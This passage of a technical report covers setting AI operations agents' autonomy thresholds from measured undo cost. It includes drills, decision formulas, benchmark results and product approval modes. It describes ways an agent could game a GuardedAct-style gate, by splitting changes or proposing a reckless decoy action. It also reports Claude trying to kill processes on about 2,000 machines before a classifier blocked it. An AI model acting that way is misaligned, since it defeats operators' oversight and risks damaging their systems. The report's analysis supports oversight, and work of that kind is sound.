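A partial undo did worse than no undo. When the system restored the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%. The agent was then presumably working from wrong information about those files. An operations agent could have the same problem if it restored a configuration but not the database that the configuration describes.

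Zhuang and colleagues state that their undo cannot reverse network requests or calls to other services, and that it does not change Git's internal records or files that hold secrets. For the payments service, most of the undo cost would be outside what this undo covers.

| System | Undo time | Completeness of the undo | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Only as part of total time per problem | Not scored | Only those that affect alerts, requests or system health |
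| SREGym | Only as part of total time to repair | Not scored | Only those that affect the final health check |
| InfraBench | No undo to time | Leftovers from repairs only | Partly, through checks on data and other machines and a review of commands |
| AgentRewind | Not in the main results | Indirectly, through task success | Indirectly, where a task requires certain files to stay unchanged |

These four benchmarks are examples, and others may score undo directly. An operator who needs undo figures for a particular agent will probably have to measure them.

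### An acceptance test for an agent's undo

The test deliberately makes the agent carry out a wrong repair and then reverse it while other people continue to work. The correct result is the state that the system would have reached if the agent had never acted:

expected state = state before the repair + later changes by others.

The payments company can produce this state with two spare cells. Both receive the same simulated payments and the same staff edits, but the agent acts in only one of them.

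1. List everything to compare, including stored records, settings, access rights, waiting messages and anything sent outside the company.
2. Save a separate copy of all this. If the agent's own checkpoint omits a setting, a comparison with that checkpoint will miss it too.
3. Give the agent a false diagnosis that leads to a wrong repair, and log the commands it runs.
4. Let other writers continue. One should work elsewhere in the cell, one should edit something the agent has changed, and one should write while the undo is running.
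5. Order the undo after a set delay and start the clock.
6. Compare the data and the service in the two cells, then restart both and compare again. The restart can expose an undo that corrected only the running system and not its saved settings.
7. Record the time taken, the later changes lost, the agent's changes that remain and any effects outside the system.

Suppose the agent receives a false report that checkout is overloaded. It lowers a limit in a configuration file and removes 40 refund notices from a queue. Over the next 20 minutes, the cell takes seven payments a minute, and an engineer raises a time limit in the same file. The tester then orders the undo. The results for this example are invented.

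| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent reports that the undo is complete | After 2 minutes |
| Service matches the second cell | After 6 minutes |
| All comparisons finish | After 11 minutes |
| Agent's changes reversed | Both |
| Later payments preserved | All 217 |
| Later edits by staff preserved | None of 1, because the undo restored the whole configuration file |
| Effects outside the system | 15 refund notices sent twice |

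The agent reported success, but the undo failed because it erased the engineer's edit. The recorded undo time should be 11 minutes rather than two. This covers only the reversal, because the tester ordered the undo and the agent didn't have to notice the problem or decide what to do. Adding the first drill's 9 minutes for noticing and 7 for deciding would bring the whole recovery to 27 minutes, which exceeds the 21.6-minute limit.

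An agent that noticed the engineer's edit and stopped would have done less damage. But the wrong limit would have stayed in place, so the attempt would still count towards the undo failure rate unless somebody resolved the conflict in time. The record should list these safe stops separately, because they take up staff time but don't lose data.

Further runs should make the undo harder. The tester can stop the agent halfway through the repair, or wait until it has declared the repair successful and closed the incident. Another run should make the backup store unavailable before the repair starts, and the agent should then refuse to begin. Waghmare and Sufi's test setup blocked the file edit every time it could not save a copy first.

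A language model may also choose different commands when it receives the same false report twice, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The log from step 3 shows which commands the test has covered. A new model version or a longer list of permitted commands can change what the agent does, so both belong on the list of changes that make earlier results expire.

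## Setting an agent's autonomy threshold from measured undo cost

An autonomy threshold separates the actions an agent may take alone from those that need a human's approval. The fault continues while the agent waits for approval. With a measured undo cost, operators can compare the harm from that delay with the risk of a wrong action.

### The decision rule

Suppose a proposed repair is right with probability p. A right repair costs nothing extra, a wrong one costs U, and waiting for a human costs D. Suppose also that the human always decides correctly. The expected loss is then (1 − p) × U if the agent acts alone and D if it asks, so it should act alone when

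(1 − p) × U < D.

The value of U depends on whether the undo works. If a successful undo costs S, a failed one costs F, and f is the undo failure rate, then

U = (1 − f) × S + f × F.

Solving the rule for p gives the lowest confidence at which the agent should act, which is 1 − D/U. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold minimises the expected cost, provided that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. The threshold approaches 1 as the cost of a wrong action rises. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to voice-controlled agents, points out that people typically know these costs only in phrases such as "hard to undo". Calculating the threshold requires numbers, and drills supply f and much of S.

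Some agents use a fixed confidence threshold instead. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes an agent that acts without telling anyone when its confidence is above 0.90, acts and notifies an operator between 0.85 and 0.90, and otherwise needs a human. A threshold of 0.90 is correct only if a wrong action costs exactly ten times as much as waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a fixed threshold but also sends every irreversible action and every action above a spending limit to a human. Its check for irreversible actions, like other yes-or-no tests of reversibility, ignores the large differences in undo cost among reversible actions.

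### A repair in one payments cell

One cell of the payments service is failing, and the agent proposes installing a corrected release there. The company estimates that the agent is right 90% of the time. If the agent is wrong, the operators will reverse the installation with the rollback they have drilled 20 times without a failure. Waiting for a human costs $2,000 in failed payments and staff time. A successful undo costs $5,000, and a failed one costs $200,000 because the operators would have to rebuild the cell's records and compensate its shops. All of these values are invented.

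If the company assumes that the undo always works, the expected loss is 0.1 × $5,000 = $500, and the agent should act. But 20 clean drills show only that f is probably no higher than 13.9%. With that bound,

U = 0.861 × 5,000 + 0.139 × 200,000 = $32,105,

and the expected loss is about $3,210, so the agent should ask.

| Evidence about the undo | Upper bound on f | Expected loss | Confidence needed | Decision at p = 0.9 |
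|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but assumed perfect | 0% | $500 | 60.0% | Act |
| 59 clean drills | 5.0% | $1,475 | 86.4% | Act |
| 20 clean drills | 13.9% | $3,210 | 93.8% | Ask |
| 20 clean drills with a correlation of 0.5 | 36.2% | $7,559 | 97.4% | Ask |

The agent and the fault are the same in every row, yet the confidence it needs ranges from 60% to over 97%. The two options cost the same when U is $20,000, which gives

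f = (20,000 − 5,000) / (200,000 − 5,000) = 7.7%.

It takes 38 clean drills to bring the bound below this, so the company needs 18 more.

Whether the agent can act today depends on the choice to use the upper bound rather than the average failure rate. After 20 clean drills, one common statistical prior gives an average failure rate of 4.5%, which would put the expected loss just under $1,400 and let the agent act. A company that cares only about its average loss, and trusts the prior, should use the average. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but more drills can lower it, whereas it is hard to check whether a prior was reasonable. When a failed undo costs $200,000, the bound seems the better default.

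### The same repair in all 20 cells

If only one cell is failing but the agent wants to install the release in all 20, waiting still costs $2,000, while a wrong action costs $100,000, 20 times as much as in a single cell. Even with a perfect undo, a 10% chance of being wrong makes the expected loss 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000. No number of drills could justify letting the agent act alone at that error rate, because it would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

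If all 20 cells are failing, waiting costs about $40,000. Both sides of the rule have grown by the same factor, so the break-even failure rate is still 7.7%. A failure rate of 5.0% would give an expected loss of $29,500 and allow the agent to act, but it isn't safe to assume that rate here because the drills reversed only one cell at a time. Reversing 20 at once might overload something the cells share, as the mass restart did in Google's us-central1 region. The record therefore still has no failure rate for this action.

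An agent could also install the release in one cell after another, with each step passing the rule. If its diagnosis is wrong in one cell, it is probably wrong in the others too, so the steps need a shared limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem. If a is the share of actions without human review, c the cost of a review, h the harm from one unreviewed action and β the rate at which errors spread, the expected cost per action is

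T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a).

The last factor accounts for unreviewed actions building on earlier unreviewed mistakes. With the book's illustrative values, the best share of unreviewed actions is 78% when the harm is about a third of the review cost, but 8% when it is four fifths. The model is conceptual and nobody has fitted it to data, but it shows why an agent that is safe for one action may not be safe for 20.

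A sensible compromise is to let the agent repair one failing cell, check the result and then ask about the rest. The human can then consider the outcome of a real repair as well as a diagnosis.

### How often the agent is right

The rule is very sensitive to p. This table keeps the costs of the one-cell example and changes only the agent's reliability.

| Probability that the repair is right | Break-even f | Clean drills needed |
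|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17.9% | 16 |
| 90% | 7.7% | 38 |
| 78% | 2.1% | 142 |
| 68% | 0.6% | 466 |
| 60% | 0% | No number is enough |

The 78% and 68% figures are the best diagnostic accuracies in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tested eleven language models on 754 faults in two applications. Newer models probably do better. But some correct answers were partly luck or guesswork. In about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it.

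A correct diagnosis can also lead to a wrong repair. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested a read-only diagnostic agent on ten staged faults. It named the correct cause every time, but reviewers judged only seven of its ten sets of recommended fixes fully usable. For one fault, it told engineers to look for a missing program image in a registry that had never held it. All six on-call engineers interviewed for the study used the diagnosis and questioned the fixes. So p has to cover the diagnosis, the choice of repair and the choice of target. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

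The agent's stated confidence is a poor source for p. Senja and colleagues dropped it from their prototype because it was badly calibrated and varied between runs of the same fault. They replaced it with a label based on how many of the agent's data requests succeeded and how many background sources it found. The label is consistent, but it measures the amount of evidence, not whether the diagnosis is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

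The models also differed in when they asked instead of acting. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or ask was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as asking, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. Fine-tuning on worked calculations raised it to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. None of these tasks involved infrastructure, but the results are a good reason to calculate the threshold in ordinary software outside the model.

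The company can measure p by letting the agent propose repairs for some months and recording which were right. If all of the first 20 proposals are correct, up to 13.9% of future ones could still be wrong, by the same arithmetic as for drills. Even with an undo failure rate of 5.0%, the expected loss would then be 0.139 × $14,750, or about $2,050, which is just high enough that the agent would have to ask.

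### Slow or careless approval

So far the human has always decided correctly. Suppose instead that the human approves a share m of the wrong repairs. Asking then costs D + (1 − p) × m × U, and the agent should act alone when

(1 − p) × (1 − m) × U < D.

After 20 clean drills, the expected loss from letting the agent act alone is $3,210. Asking a human first costs $2,000, so it is worthwhile only if the human catches at least 62% of wrong repairs.

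Many reviewers may fall far short of that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong repairs, asking in the payments example would cost

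2,000 + 0.864 × 3,210 = $4,774,

which is more than acting alone. The agent is no safer than before, so the company should first try to improve the review.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem for operations teams, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own systems at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was introducing an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. In its usage data, users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently read plans more carefully. An operations agent could therefore request approval for one plan per incident, with the undo-cost record attached.

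Humans also reject repairs that would have worked, which prolongs the fault and makes asking more expensive still.

Slow approval increases D. If finding an engineer at 3 a.m. raises D to $6,000, the break-even failure rate rises to 28.2%, and 20 clean drills are enough for the agent to act alone. This calculation leaves U unchanged, but U should also rise at night, because a wrong repair may go unnoticed for longer and destroy more data. A company could also give its agent more freedom simply because it employs too few engineers. It should recalculate both costs for the night shift and compare the result with the price of a better on-call rota.

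### GuardedAct's rollback confidence

GuardedAct is the full name of the system that Cai and colleagues published in September 2026, and it turns reversibility and blast radius into an autonomy threshold. A language model proposes a ranked list of named actions. A simulator replays the last five minutes of measurements on a simplified copy of the service and predicts the effects of each action over 60 seconds. It counts a service as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. Adding up the traffic-weighted effects on services within three links gives the blast radius B. The rollback confidence is then

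RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r),

where Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates for that incident and r is the reversibility score for the type of action. If RC is at least θ, a threshold set by the operator, GuardedAct carries out the action. Otherwise it asks a human. The default value of θ is 0.6.

In 500 trials on a test application with 30 running components, GuardedAct did much better than a model acting directly.

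| Result | Model acting directly | Fixed rulebook | Named actions without simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

Restricting the model to named actions produced more than half of the reduction in harm, before any simulation or gate was added. The mean recovery time was about a minute, which can hardly include a realistic wait for a human decision, since that took seven minutes in the payments drill. The trials therefore measure the benefit of asking a human but probably not the full delay it causes.

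Raising the threshold θ from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it also cut the recovery rate from 94% to 65% and raised the share of actions sent to humans from 5% to 80%. Cai and colleagues recommend a value between 0.55 and 0.70. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky actions that caused further failures. That result is hard to reconcile with the trade-off, because recovery was highest at a threshold of 0.3, where the gate stopped only 5% of actions.

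The formula has a more serious problem. A configuration rollback has a reversibility score of 0.90. Since B can never exceed Bmax, its rollback confidence is at least

1 − 1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.90.

A configuration rollback scores at least 0.90, so it passes every threshold in the tested range, however many users it affects. In the payments service, rolling back the fraud checker's configuration would pass even though it would put 42% of requests at risk. The off-switch Cloudflare used in December 2025 was also a configuration change. Service returned about a minute after engineers reverted it, but customers accounting for 28% of the company's traffic had already been getting errors for more than 20 minutes.

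The score also depends on what else the model happens to propose. Suppose its only candidate is restarting a minor service, with a blast radius of 0.05. B equals Bmax, so the restart scores its reversibility of 0.10 and goes to a human. If the model adds a reckless second candidate with a blast radius of 0.50, the restart scores

1 − (0.05 / 0.50) × 0.90 = 0.91

and goes ahead automatically. Nothing about the restart or the service has changed. Dividing by a fixed maximum, such as the service's total traffic, would remove this effect. Operators would still need a separate limit on blast radius to stop a configuration rollback that reaches everyone.

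The reversibility scores are based on 30 hand-labelled recovery traces for five types of action, or six per type if the traces were evenly divided. Even six successful drills in a row would leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate, so six traces are too few to support a score of 0.90. In the trials, 90% of GuardedAct's attempted rollbacks succeeded. A 10% failure rate would be too high for the agent to act alone in the one-cell example, where the limit is 7.7%.

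### Separate limits for separate risks

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits for blast radius, irreversibility and uncertainty. An action that exceeds any limit cannot go ahead, however well it scores on the others. In one test, a payment service lost part of its network connection. The obvious repair was a restart, but its irreversibility was 0.59 against a limit of 0.55, so the system rejected it and drained connections instead. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

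The irreversibility value comes from a model trained on rollback logs, in which a rollback counts as successful only if it finished within a time limit, so the value is close to the undo failure rate. A general score for a type of action is of little use in a specific case. Dai and colleagues' value for draining connections in that incident corresponds to a reversibility of 0.88, while Cai and colleagues give draining 0.20. The two operations may differ in detail, but an operator who copied either score could be badly wrong.

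On a test application with 41 services, 11.2% of the system's decisions led to a failed or harmful repair, compared with 18.3% for a fixed rulebook. Part of the improvement came from asking humans in 36.5% of cases. Four alternative methods, adjusted to ask about equally often, still had rates of 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the system with separate limits. Replacing the diagnosis with a random one in 30% of incidents raised the system's rate to 15.1%, a modest increase given how many diagnoses were replaced.

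Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within it. The system slightly exceeded the operator's 10% limit on failed or harmful repairs, and it reached 7.8% when the limit was 5%. The training records came from a simulated operator, so performance on a company's own incident logs could be worse.

The system asks on-call staff less often when they are busy. At a load of 0.8 out of 1, it sent them 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. This fits the rule, since busy engineers take longer to respond. But staff are often busy because something serious is happening, and a wrong repair may be especially damaging then.

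### Approval modes in current products

Microsoft's operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, can run any action available through Azure's command-line tool, according to *Execute mitigations*. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits for an administrator, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents, yet the default for incident response plans is Autonomous. An earlier version of the documentation, *Run modes*, gave Review as the default and described an agent-wide setting that capped the autonomy of every plan. That setting now applies only to plans without a mode of their own.

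Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then automate the kinds they always approve. Those approvals are weak evidence for autonomy. Ten approvals in a month would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, even if the reviewer had checked each one carefully, and they would provide no information about undoing the actions. Review mode also covers only infrastructure operations, so the agent can send e-mails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds separate controls.

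AWS has been more restrictive with its DevOps Agent, which gained the ability to change resources on 25 August 2026. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) reports that an operator must approve every change, after which the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation only. The agent refuses to delete resources even with approval. In Takayama's test, it repaired a network route but could not restore a deleted firewall rule because AWS did not yet support that action. According to AWS, the agent's mitigation plans include steps for reverting a change, but those steps count as declared in an undo-cost record until someone runs them.

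Anthropic made automated approval the default for many users of Claude Code in August 2026. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

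Google's approach is closest to a calculated threshold. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system in which every proposed action gets a risk check based on active incidents, ongoing deployments, the time of day and the error budget (the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period). New agents start with human approval and gain autonomy in stages. None of these products' approval rules depends on a measured undo failure rate.

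Irreversible actions appear to be rare in practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 998,481 actions by agents that use Anthropic's models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. By contrast, more than half of the state-changing tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are irreversible in their broadest use. Agents evidently use reversible tools, or the reversible functions of each tool, much more often.

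The 0.8% is an estimate. Claude classified each action without seeing the rest of the sequence it belonged to. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering. Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been simulations and that there may have been human review that it could not see. The estimate amounts to roughly 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample and does not measure the undo cost of the other 990,000.

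### Rare but very large losses

An expected loss can look acceptable because a disaster is unlikely. In the one-cell example with an undo failure rate of 5.0%, each unapproved repair has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of costing $200,000. If the agent makes two such repairs a month, the chance of at least one failed undo in a year is

1 − 0.995²⁴ = 11.3%.

A large company could accept that as a cost of doing business. In the 20-cell version, the loss would be $4 million, which might put a small company out of business.

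The cost of a failed undo is also the least certain number in the rule, because drills are designed to avoid real damage. If the true cost were $2 million instead of $200,000, the break-even failure rate would fall to 0.75% and the company would need 397 clean drills, which makes more drilling a poor solution.

Operators should therefore add a fixed limit on the loss an agent may risk alone, however unlikely that loss is. With a limit of $250,000, the repair in one cell could still qualify, but the repair in all 20 could not. Actions that cannot be undone should also go to a human, so the yes-or-no test of reversibility remains useful as a second condition. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, an executive at Rubrik, a security company that sells a rollback product for agents, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

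Such limits also stop accidents that affect many machines at once. Anthropic reports that Claude, during a long internal session, tried to kill processes on about 2,000 running components and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier caught the commands, but a simple cap on the number of machines per action would also have caught them, without judging the agent's intentions.

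### Granting, expiring and revoking autonomy

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a budgeted privilege, limited by money, risk and human attention. For an operations agent, each grant should cover one action and one scope, such as installing a release in a single cell. The payments company could require the following before it grants permission:

- The expected loss is below the cost of waiting when the company uses cautious bounds for both p and f.
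- The largest possible loss is within the fixed limit.
- The drills covered the same scope, data format and kind of undo that the agent would use.

The agent should run further checks immediately before each action, because conditions change. The backup store must be reachable, and no other incident or traffic peak should be in progress. The agent should also save the earlier state somewhere its own action cannot damage. An adviser at PwC told IT Brew that critical changes should run through a fixed script, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. If the agent retries failed repairs, as STRATUS does, its permission should limit the number of attempts per incident.

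Permission should end automatically when the evidence for it no longer applies.

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The record format, an access key or the database version changes | The drill results expire, and the agent must ask |
| The agent gets a new model or new commands | Its record of correct repairs expires, and so do tests of its own undo |
| A drill result is six months old | The result no longer counts, and the company recalculates the bound |
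| Outages use up the month's 43.2 minutes | The agent must ask until the next month |
| An undo fails | The agent must ask immediately |

The manuals and contact lists needed for an undo should also have expiry dates. AWS warns that companies often write emergency manuals and contact lists once, and that these later refer to retired systems and people who have moved on.

If the company has 38 clean drills and then one failed undo, the upper bound rises from 7.6% to 11.6% and the expected loss rises to about $2,760, so the agent loses its permission. It needs 21 more clean drills to regain it, unless a repair justifies starting a new count.

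These rules make autonomy expensive to maintain. With a six-month expiry, the company would need about three drills every two weeks to keep 38 current results. Suppose the agent makes this repair twice a month. Each time it acts alone, the company saves at most $1,500, which is the $2,000 cost of waiting minus the $500 expected loss with a perfect undo. Twelve repairs in six months save up to $18,000, or about $470 per drill. If a drill costs more than that, the savings from autonomy don't cover the drills, although the drills have other uses. Automation can make drills cheaper, as AWS's weekly practice runs for traffic shifts show. For rare repairs with an expensive undo, continuing to ask a human will often be cheaper.

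The six engineers in Senja and colleagues' study favoured a similar gradual approach, but based it on experience with correct output rather than on a formula. They would start with a list of permitted commands, then allow changes that can only restrict access. They also wanted to approve changes before the agent made them, and none proposed full autonomy.

### Manipulated measurements

Once an agent's permissions depend on a number, people have a reason to improve the number instead of the system. A team that wants fewer night calls could drill on the smallest cell at the quietest hour, stop the clock early, relabel each failed drill as a rehearsal or raise its estimate of D. None of this requires dishonesty, since each choice may seem reasonable to an engineer who already trusts the agent.

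The best protection is to have different people request the permission and produce the evidence. Someone outside the team can choose the cell and the hour at random and keep a log of all attempts, including abandoned ones. The agent should not estimate its own p or blast radius, because a model under pressure to finish repairs could learn to split one large change into many small ones, or to add a drastic alternative that makes its preferred action look safe under a formula like GuardedAct's. Adding up the reach of all the agent's actions in an incident prevents the splitting.

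The company can also compare its predictions with what happens after it grants permission. If the agent is right 90% of the time, about three of its next 30 unapproved repairs should be wrong. Seven or more would be wrong less than 3% of the time, so the company could withdraw permission and investigate if the count reaches seven. The check works only if somebody also examines the repairs that seemed to succeed, since a fault may clear by itself after a repair that did nothing.
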